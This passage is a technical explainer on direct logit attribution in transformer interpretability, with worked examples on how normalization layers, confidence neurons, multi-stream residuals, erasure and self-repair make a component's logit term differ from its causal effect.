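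The constant also affects the total. TransformerLens reports log-odds of 3.34 for "Mary" over "John" after "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". When Mary gives the bag instead, the log-odds of "John" over "Mary" are 3.20. These totals are close, but the final bias favours "John" by about 1, so all the other terms must add up to about 4.3 in the first sentence and only 2.2 in the second. TransformerLens includes both versions of every prompt so that this bias cancels in the average.

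### Labels, Sudoku and everyday reasoning

Newer studies apply the method to larger models and other tasks. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the prompt labels twelve sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a thirteenth. In the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B, the right label led by 0.68 on average. Heads in layers 30–35 contributed 0.66, heads in layers 21–29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11, so the rest of the model contributed almost nothing on net. The heads in layers 21–29 look up the matching label and the later heads largely pass the result on, but the later heads get more credit because direct logit attribution credits whichever component writes last.

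Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. It has one token for each of the 729 possible placements of a digit in a cell, and it solved 97.5% of test puzzles. Many of its middle-layer heads specialize in a region of the board, such as three adjacent columns. Using direct logit attribution, they found that these heads lower the logits for placing a digit in a column that already contains it and raise them if the digit is missing. They then replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own region and fell slightly in a comparison region.

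In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked whether people and language models reason about everyday situations from abstract rules or from familiar content. If a painting or a city is north of Ali, it is still north of him after he turns around. Yet both people and models did better with cities. The researchers swapped either the content (a vase for the painting) or the relation (south for north) and measured how much each attention head's contribution to the correct answer changed.

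Removing the most content-sensitive heads made the model's pattern of successes and errors much less like people's. Removing the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than removing random ones. Studdiford and Lupyan used direct logit attribution to estimate what swapping a head's output would do. This takes little compute, which let them extend the analysis to 15 models, and they report that the estimates agreed closely with actual removals on their prompts. Their formula leaves out the final scale r. Within one prompt this doesn't affect the ranking of heads, because r divides every term, but r can differ between the prompts they compare.

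### Attribution graphs

A list of heads and MLP layers shows which components wrote to the output but not what information they used. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the sum backwards through the model and splits it into smaller parts. It replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce their outputs from a large set of learned features. Only about a hundred features are active at each position in the text, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as being inside an acronym.

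For a given prompt, they run the original model and hold two things at their recorded values: the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the scales in the normalization layers. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real MLP layers. What remains is linear except for the threshold that each feature's input must pass before the feature becomes active. The influence of one feature on a later one is then

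contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If an earlier feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input. Each feature's input, like each logit, is the sum of such contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus any constant. Drawing the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph.

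In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph takes as given. The graph can show what information a head moved to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from. This is a large omission because, as a follow-up post in the Transformer Circuits Thread points out, features at different positions can affect each other only through attention.

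The error terms make the total match the model's output exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues caution that the underlying mechanism may still differ from the model's. Without the error terms and the fixed values, their largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. When they altered features to test the graphs, the effects were mostly of the kind the graphs predicted. They also prune the graphs to make them readable, typically removing about nine in ten nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained, so the remaining contributions no longer add up to the full output.

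### Choosing the rival

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so a component's contribution to a single logit doesn't show whether it made that word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, and splits that word's logit among the model's components. The late MLP layers added 12.4 to the logit when the model used the word anyway and 9.7 when it obeyed. The difference of 2.7 doesn't by itself show that these layers caused the failures, because if they also raised every other word's logit by 2.7, the increase had no effect on the model's choice.

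*Every Component Is a Lookup* deals with this by subtracting the average unembedding column from the chosen token's column. The subtraction compares the token with the average of the whole vocabulary, most of which was never a plausible next word. It is unnecessary when the comparison is between two named answers.

The choice of comparison token can change the components' contributions even if it hardly changes the total log-odds. In another of TransformerLens' examples, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09, "the" has 15.38 and "John" has 15.35. The log-odds of "Mary" are therefore 2.71 over "the" and 2.74 over "John". A head that raises the logits of all names by 1 contributes 1 to the first comparison and 0 to the second. A head that lowers only the logit of "John" contributes only to the second.

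A model's measured accuracy also depends on which tokens the correct answer is compared with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on the indirect-object task, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. The gap is probably because the 2026 paper requires the correct name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name, though differences in the sentences may also contribute.

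The Sudoku model is an extreme case. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in its last MLP layer that become active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. The output weights of such a neuron raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell by about 3.00 per unit of activity, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 among the nine. The neuron therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's choice of a 7 over a 4 in that cell, but it may be the main reason the model filled in that cell and not another. Disabling the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The correct digit usually had a higher logit than the other eight before these neurons acted, so someone who compared only the digits within the cell would miss the neurons' effect.

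### Choosing the parts

We can divide the same log-odds among different parts. An MLP layer's term is the sum of its neurons' terms, and a head's term is a sum over the positions it attends to. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on "Mary", 20% on the two occurrences of "John" and 20% on words that favour neither name. If it would add 4 to the log-odds of "Mary" by reading only "Mary", and −4 by reading only "John", its term is

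0.6 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6

If a head contributes 2.4 from one position and −0.8 from another, a list of contributions by head shows only the total, 1.6. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits heads' contributions by position to compare two sources of text in a prompt.

By the middle layers, however, the stream at "Mary" also holds information that earlier heads brought there from other words, so crediting a position is not the same as crediting its word. *Every Component Is a Lookup* credits the words themselves by tracing each contribution back through the layers to the embeddings.

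The most useful level of detail for splitting the logits varies. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines 50 small transformers that distinguish two kinds of elliptic curve, using data about each curve at a series of prime numbers. The second MLP layer's average contribution was 7.5 times that of an individual head, so the paper then examines that layer's neurons. The primes that mattered most were not the ones that received the most attention.

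The parts can also be pieces of information instead of pieces of the model. The four heads that steer the name movers pass on two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, and copied these heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. With the wrong position, the log-odds of the right name fell from 3.55 to −0.99. With a random name, they fell to 2.45. The six combinations they tried roughly fit

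log-odds = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if the name is random. The average error was 7% of the original log-odds. All six measured values were higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so a constant would improve the fit. In this sum, nearly all of the 3.55 comes from information in four heads that are not among the main direct contributors.

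When parts overlap, the split can also depend on the order in which they are removed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the scores that determine a head's attention among learned features. When two features share some directions in the model's internal space, whichever one the researcher removes first gets the credit for the shared part. The chain rule for weights of evidence also divides credit between dependent observations by their order.

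### What a weight of evidence would require

A head's term can be a weight of evidence only if it corresponds to a definite observation. The individual words the head reads can't serve as that observation, because a word's contribution to the term isn't fixed. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so if a new word took half of it, the contributions of "Mary" and "John" in the example would halve, from 2.4 and −0.8 to 1.2 and −0.4, although neither name had changed.

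We could instead treat the head's whole output as the observation. Its weight would then be the logarithm of the ratio between how often the head produces such an output when "Mary" comes next and how often it does so when "John" comes next. Direct logit attribution doesn't measure either frequency, because it uses only the model's weights and a single run. To check whether the head's term matches this weight, we could use the forensic test of calibration. We would collect many texts in which one of two names comes next, and see whether a term of 2 occurs 7.4 times as often when the first name is correct as when the second is.

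The test requires specifying a population of texts. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the repeated name is never the right answer, so the repetition has infinite weight as evidence against that name. An average log-odds of 3.56 can be calibrated only for a wider range of text, where the repeated name sometimes comes next.

Even if every head passed this test separately, the weights might not add. The three name movers copy the same name from the same place, so their outputs overlap, like the three reporters' accounts of one witness's answer. The two opposing heads read the same name but contribute negative terms, and the presence of "Mary" in the sentence cannot be evidence both for and against "Mary". Those negative terms make more sense as corrections to the name movers, like the coefficient of −2.803 that logistic regression could give to a duplicated column. The training loss depends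 on the probability the model gives the correct next token, which depends on the total and not on how it is divided among the heads. The heads' combined term could therefore come close to a weight of evidence even if no single head's term does.

The total log-odds can also favor the wrong name. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about the right name between the trip to the store and the gift of milk, saying, for example, that Mary had a good day. This has no obvious bearing on who receives the milk, but such additions cut the average log-odds of the right name from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John left the log-odds almost unchanged, at 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

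In Sudoku, if a column already contains a 7, the rules forbid another 7 in that column, so the weight of evidence against it is infinite. Removing one of the specialized heads raised the logits of such placements by less than 2. The head responds to a definite piece of evidence, but the size of its output reflects how the model divides the computation among its components rather than how strong the evidence is.

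## Why normalization layers make the split inexact

Direct logit attribution holds the final normalization scale, r, fixed, but removing a component changes r, which rescales every other component's term. A component's term can therefore differ in size, and even in sign, from the drop in log-odds when that component is removed. This is a problem for premise 4 even when the removal doesn't change the output of any later layer.

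### The step that doesn't add

LayerNorm and RMSNorm apply these formulas to a vector x with n entries:

LayerNorm(x) = gain × (x − mean of x) / σ + bias

RMSNorm(x) = gain × x / r, where r = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries. The gain and bias each have one learned number per entry. Both layers add a tiny constant, ε, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

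With the scale fixed, LayerNorm is a linear map plus a constant, so the centring, gain and bias don't prevent an exact split.

Normalization layers make the split inexact because they divide each vector by its own size. With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 4) into (0, 1.41), which add up to (1.41, 1.41), but it turns the sum of the original vectors, (3, 4), into (0.85, 1.13). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that engineers can merge the centring, gain and bias into neighbouring layers, but the model has to redo the division for every input.

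### Two components with one scale

Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to an empty stream, and the readout direction d (the column for "Mary" minus the column for "John") is (1, 1). The scale is r = √((9 + 16) / 2) = 3.536, and the log-odds are 7 / 3.536 = 1.980.

| Component | Term with r fixed | Log-odds without the component | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.849 | 1.414 | 0.566 |
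| (0, 4) | 1.131 | 1.414 | 0.566 |
| Sum | 1.980 | | 1.131 |

The terms add up to the log-odds, but neither term equals the drop in log-odds when we remove its component. Without (3, 0), the scale falls to 2.828, so the other component's term rises from 1.131 to 1.414, which offsets a third of the removed term. This rescaling is one source of the self-repair that researchers see when they disable parts of a model. The two drops are equal although the terms differ, and they add up to only 1.131 of the total log-odds of 1.980.

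The drops are equal because normalization discards the stream's length and keeps only its direction. In this example, the log-odds are 2 times the cosine of the angle between the stream and d. The full stream is about 8 degrees from d, and each component alone is 45 degrees from d, whatever its length. In general, the log-odds cannot exceed √n times the length of d, plus any constant from the bias.

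A short formula relates the term to the drop. If r′ is the scale after the removal, then

drop = component's own term − (r/r′ − 1) × sum of the other terms

For (3, 0), this gives 0.849 − 0.25 × 1.131 = 0.566.

In a real model with hundreds of components, removing one usually changes r only slightly, but the other terms can add up to far more than that component's term. Suppose removing a head lowers r by 1% and the other terms total 3.5. The log-odds then drop by about 0.035 less than the head's term. This difference hardly matters if the head's term is 1, but it is half the term if the term is 0.07.

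### A component with no term

Now let the stream have three entries, (3, 4, 0), and let d be (1, 1, 0). The scale is 2.887 and the log-odds are 2.425. Another component then adds (0, 0, 12). Because d is zero in the third position, this component's term is 0, and a list ordered by size would put it last. But it raises the scale to 7.506, which cuts the log-odds to 0.933 and the probability of "Mary" from 92% to 72%.

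A component's term can also have the wrong sign. If the component had written (1, 0, 12), its term would have been +0.13, but removing it would have raised the log-odds from 1.04 to 2.42.

Ordinary evidence can work similarly. News that a witness was drunk doesn't by itself favor yes or no, but it lowers the weight of whatever the witness said. By the chain rule, the news has a weight of 0 if it comes before the testimony and a negative weight if it comes after a "yes". Likewise, the component that writes (0, 0, 12) contributes 0 if we add it to the stream first and −1.49 if we add it last.

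### Why gradient times input sums to zero

Another common way to assign credit is gradient times input, which multiplies a component's output by the rate at which the log-odds change with that output. In a linear model, this gives exactly the terms of the sum. But if r is free to vary, the credits of all the components add up to zero.

To see why, write the log-odds as L(s) = s·d / r, where s is the final stream. If we multiply the whole stream by a number k, then s·d and r both grow k times, so

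L(ks) = L(s)

Since L doesn't change with k, its derivative with respect to k is zero. At k = 1, that derivative is the dot product of s with the gradient of L. The stream is the sum of the component outputs c₁, c₂ and so on, which gives

c₁·∇L + c₂·∇L + … = s·∇L = 0

In the example with two components, the gradient is (0.0453, −0.0339). The component (3, 0) gets a credit of +0.136 and (0, 4) gets −0.136. The second credit is negative because making (0, 4) slightly longer would turn the stream further from d. Removing it would turn the stream even further from d and lower the log-odds by 0.566.

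*Transforming Rank* (2026) describes the derivative of RMSNorm as a rescaling combined with a projection that removes one direction. That direction is the stream's own, because a change along it only changes the stream's length, which RMSNorm normalizes away.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the corresponding result for LayerNorm. The share of the total credit that survives the layer is

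ε / (ε + variance of the entries)

With an ε of 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance is left. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. To prevent it, they treat the scale as a constant when calculating the gradient. At the final normalization layer, this gives the same terms as direct logit attribution.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed the division from GPT-2. They replaced σ in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens, and trained the model further to let it adapt. Replacing every σ at once irreparably damaged the model, so they replaced them one at a time. In GPT-2 small, this took 37 replacements over 84 training steps, starting with the norms before the MLP layers and ending with the final norm. A penalty during training kept the stream's standard deviation similar at different positions in the text.

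The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers gave copies of the models the same amount of further training but left LayerNorm in place. The table gives the loss, the average negative log of the probability that a model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Original | Further training only | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
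| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The increase of 0.086 in GPT-2 small means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 8% lower than in the original model. For GPT-2 XL, it is about 2.5% lower. Longer training didn't close the gap to the comparison models.

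The test set for these losses excluded characters that never occurred in the extra training text. When those characters were included, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm rose to 130. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the increase, some with losses in the millions on a single token. A final normalization layer makes losses this large impossible because it limits how large the log-odds can get.

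Baroni and colleagues measured how much direct logit attribution differs from the effect of removing an attention head. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they subtracted each head's output in turn from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and recalculated the normalization. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution.

| GPT-2 small | Average error, as a share of the average effect | 95% interval |
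|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Further training only | 58% | 39–75% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The 0% follows from the algebra, since there is no longer a scale that can change. The measured 49% is large enough to make the terms a poor guide to the effect of removing a typical head, even before later layers respond. Because it is an average over all heads, the terms for particular heads, such as the name movers, may be more or less accurate.

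The 49% also refers to single logits, and the error for log-odds may be smaller because a change in r shifts any total in proportion to that total's size. In the TransformerLens example, "Mary" had a logit of 18.09 but a log-odds of 2.74 over "John", so a 1% change in r would move the logit by 0.18 and the log-odds by 0.03.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, another popular estimate, more accurate. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's computation with its value from another prompt and reruns the rest. Activation patching is slow when there are many parts to test, so attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying gradients by the changes in value. LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of its errors, because the gradient through LayerNorm vanishes along the residual stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues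 compared the two methods on 480 prompts from the indirect-object task, patching the residual stream before each layer. They found that the errors were on average very slightly larger without LayerNorm, and concluded that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause most of the error.

The exact terms also come from a model that differs from the one people use. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the vector at the first position in a text normally grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of the vectors at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first position also falls, from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in drawing conclusions about the original models from the altered ones.

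### Confidence neurons

Real models have components like the one that writes (0, 0, 12). In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. They call these entropy neurons, while Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons.

These neurons write in directions that the unembedding shrinks to nearly nothing. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream. When a confidence neuron writes there, the stream vector gets longer, the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number, and all the logit differences shrink together. The ranking of the tokens stays almost the same, but the model becomes less confident.

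To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity over 25,600 tokens and measured the change in the loss, once with the LayerNorm scale recalculated and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large one for six confidence neurons, and in some cases the frozen version captured only a small fraction of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues note that direct logit attribution would miss such neurons, which they found in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

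The result for random neurons is consistent with the 49% error for attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average, which changes the length of the stream less than deleting a whole head's output does. The loss also depends only on differences between logits. The error from freezing the scale therefore depends on the component, the baseline and the quantity measured.

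Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm's division. In the original GPT-2 medium, fixing the three strongest confidence neurons at their average values lowered the entropy of the output (a measure of how uncertain the model is) by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same three neurons still had large output weights, but fixing them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

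The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The silenced neurons are probably only part of the explanation. In GPT-2 small, holding the top three neurons fixed in the comparison model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

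Confidence neurons can rescale the whole sum by a different factor at each token. Global calibration of the voice-comparison system also rescaled the whole sum, but it used the same factor for every pair of recordings. Confidence neurons help set the strength of the model's total evidence, but no term in the sum reflects their effect.

### Exact sums from frozen factors

Holding r constant is one case of a more general method. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observes that every operation in many modern transformers has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. In RMSNorm, the matrix contains the gain divided by r. In attention, it contains the attention weights. Golden runs the model, freezes all these matrices at their recorded values and obtains

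output = M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + …

with one matrix M and one embedding x for each token of the text. For Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, this sum reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's number format.

This precision holds only for the input that produced the matrices. For example, we can write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3, which leaves 3x. This correctly gives 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Golden reports that the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the original input. He adds that this matters less for language models, since they only receive the embeddings of actual tokens. But premise 4 concerns what would happen without a certain word, and a text without that word is a new input with new matrices.

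Layer-wise relevance propagation also relies on frozen factors. It passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules, so that the shares in each layer add up to the same total. Ali and colleagues' version holds the normalization scales and attention weights constant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also freezes part of each activation function, and uses the resulting coefficients instead of ordinary gradients in attribution patching.

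On 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task, they compared both estimates with full activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and their method had a correlation of 0.956. Estimates with such a high correlation are nearly proportional to the effects, but their sizes could still be wrong. Because the method freezes several factors at once, we can't tell from this result which one mattered most. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm didn't improve attribution patching, which suggests that the scale wasn't the main factor, although they tested a smaller model and patched it at a different place.

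You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, criticize a rival set of rules called AttnLRP. Where two quantities are multiplied, AttnLRP gives half the credit to each. The outcome then depends on how the program groups the multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Calculation | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
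| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drop if the number becomes 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both splits add up to 24, but neither matches the effect of setting one number to zero. You et al. found the same problem in two small image classifiers that computed the same function with their multiplications grouped differently. The two classifiers' AttnLRP credits had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and close to zero with the effect of blanking out single pixels.

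They also compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' rules on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the change in the output when they masked one word. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' rules, which hold attention weights constant, and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. So the criticism applies to the rules for products and attention weights, not to the frozen normalization scale. Freezing more factors helped here, but even a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation between words unexplained.

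### Extra norms and logit caps

Many newer models add further normalization layers, and their effect on the sum depends on where they sit. *Transforming Rank* distinguishes three places:

- **Before a component.** The norm changes what the component reads, but its output still goes into the stream as a plain addition.
- **On a component's output.** The sum over layers still works, but dividing an attention layer's term among its heads now requires freezing a second scale, because the heads share the norm.
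- **On the stream after each addition.** Every layer rescales everything that earlier layers wrote, so a component's term contains one frozen scale for each later norm.

Some models also normalize the vectors that determine where a head attends. This affects only the attention weights, which direct logit attribution treats as fixed.

A logit cap causes a different problem. Google's Gemma 2 models replace each final logit z with 30 × tanh(z / 30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This cap turns logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" into 16.18 and 14.14, shrinking the log-odds from 2.74 to 2.04. If both logits had been 10 lower, the log-odds after the cap would have been 2.61. A component that raises every logit equally therefore changes the log-odds under a cap, though it normally has no effect on them. The terms add up to the log-odds before the cap, so splitting the model's actual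 log-odds requires another frozen factor.

### Streams that are no longer plain sums

Several models from 2026 change the residual stream itself. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its output with the same weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream therefore grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks.

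The open-weight models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, keep several streams side by side. At each layer,

layer input = A × streams

new streams = B × streams + C × layer output

The model calculates A, B and C from the current contents of the streams. A combines the streams into one input for the layer, B mixes their existing contents, and C distributes the layer's output among them. If we record all three, we can still write the final streams as an exact sum over components, but each output is multiplied by its own layer's C and by the B of every later layer.

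According to *mHC* (2025), an earlier paper from DeepSeek, unrestricted mixing made training unstable, so the design requires each row and column of B to add up to 1. This limits the distortion because later mixing moves a component's output between streams but preserves its total across them, apart from small numerical errors. If the last step gave all the streams equal weight, C would be the only new factor in a component's term. With unequal weights, the term also depends on which stream the output ends up in.

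Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, which replace the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and that each weighted average combines at most nine sources, including the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses attention residuals, with new weights calculated for every token. In the version that *DepthBench* (2026) tests, the final output step also takes a weighted average of earlier outputs, combining 49 sources in a 24-layer model.

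A component's term in such a model is its usual term multiplied by the weight of its source. The weights add up to 1, so each term depends on the other sources, much as it depends on the other components through the normalization scale. If the weight of one source rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the total weight of the others falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and their terms halve on average even if r stays the same. Removing a component can change these weights as well as r, which is a second reason its term can differ from the effect of removing it.

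*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes another variant, with a wider stream and gates that control how much each layer reads from it. To trace which layers feed which, the paper calculates one layer's contribution to another as the amount written, divided by the root mean square at the time of reading, then multiplied by the gain and the gate. This is the frozen-scale term with the gate as an additional frozen factor.

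Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four DeepSeek-style streams. With the mixing matrices frozen, they set two streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage this undid. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 84% of the damage and restoring the second undid 59%.

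These figures add up to 143%, but that doesn't by itself show that the two streams carry overlapping information. Peng and colleagues measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams had equal, additive effects on the logits, restoring either one would halve the change and undo about 75% of the damage, for a total of 150%. Testing whether the streams' contributions add would require measuring log-odds.

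## Direct contributions and total causal effects

A component's term in direct logit attribution measures only its direct effect, which is the change in the log-odds if we remove its output at the last step and keep everything else fixed. Premise 4 is about the total effect, which we get by removing the output and recomputing everything after it. The two effects can differ severalfold, even with the normalization scale frozen.

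### Three components in a chain

Suppose head A finds the right name in the text, head B copies the name that A found, and MLP layer C pushes back against whatever B wrote:

term of A = 0.2

term of B = 2.0 if A is active, otherwise 0

term of C = 0.5 − 0.6 × term of B

In the intact model, C's term is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the log-odds of the right name are 0.2 + 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.5. The table shows the terms after we remove one component and recompute the others.

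| Removed | A | B | C | Log-odds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.5 | |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 | −0.7 |

B's direct contribution to the log-odds is ten times A's, but removing A lowers the log-odds more than removing B does, because A works mainly through B. Removing B lowers the log-odds by less than half of B's direct contribution, because C stops offsetting it. Only C's direct contribution equals the drop in log-odds when the component is removed, because no later component reads C's output.

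The terms add up to 1.5, but the drops add up to 1.1. Total effects overlap, so they don't split the log-odds among the components. The drops for A and B both include the loss of B's output, so removing A and B together lowers the log-odds by 1.0, not 1.8.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Far more components write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear out old information to make room. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers of eight heads and a 512-dimensional stream. A later component reads an earlier component's output from the stream and writes its negative, which the paper calls erasure.

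To measure erasure, they calculate how much of a vector b another vector a contains:

projection ratio = a·b / b·b

If an early head writes (2, 0) and a later one writes (−1.8, 1), the ratio of their dot product to the early head's squared length is −3.6 / 4 = −0.9, so the later head removes 90% of what the early head wrote.

They followed the output of one head in the first layer through 300 samples of training text. Nearly all of it was still in the residual stream after the second layer, but only 12% was left after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer produced output that opposed it. The median projection ratio of their combined output was −0.907, and half of the values lay between −1.128 and −0.700. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the information those six heads copy, 91% of the early head's output stayed in the stream, so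 the six heads were responding to it.

Now suppose the early head's output happens to point partly towards "Mary" and gets a term of +2.0. Six later heads remove 90% of that output, and their terms total −1.8. Only a tenth of the original vector reaches the unembedding, where it contributes 0.2. Because the split is linear, the terms correctly sum to this value. In a list ordered by size, however, the early head seems to raise the log-odds of "Mary" strongly and the later heads seem to lower them strongly, although neither has much influence on the answer.

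In GELU-4L the cancellation was less complete. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two next tokens at every position in 30 texts. The early head's term had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the later heads' terms that responded to it. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's term.

The researchers also looked for tokens that the early head's output favours, and wrote four prompts that end naturally in one of them. One prompt is about something in a cupboard that is either on the top or on the "bottom". The head's term for "bottom" over "top" was large. It hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, but the same replacement greatly changed the terms of the other heads that had seemed most important on these prompts.

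A term that is the same for every text belongs with the constant, because it can't be the weight of anything in the text. If the head produces the same output whether "bottom" or "top" comes next, that output has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of 0.

Janiak and colleagues designed these prompts to expose the problem and studied only one head in one small model, so we can't tell from their results how common erasure is. Large cancelling terms, however, are common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logits of 18 models among individual neurons and attention channels. The terms against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. In a model that Oskin trained with the architecture of GPT-2 small, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. Erasure would produce this pattern, but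 so would thousands of small, unrelated terms.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads took over some of the copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found, in *The Hydra Effect*, that when they removed a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and could teach it to cope with losing them. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most probable token, as C does in the chain.

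Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text and gave the effect a definition:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own term

If a head has a term of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the chain, removing B gives a self-repair of −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2.

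They removed each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, across a million tokens, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by less, on average, than the head's term, but the rest of the model rarely compensated fully. The compensation also varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable terms, they found no clear correlation between its term on a token and the effect of removing it there.

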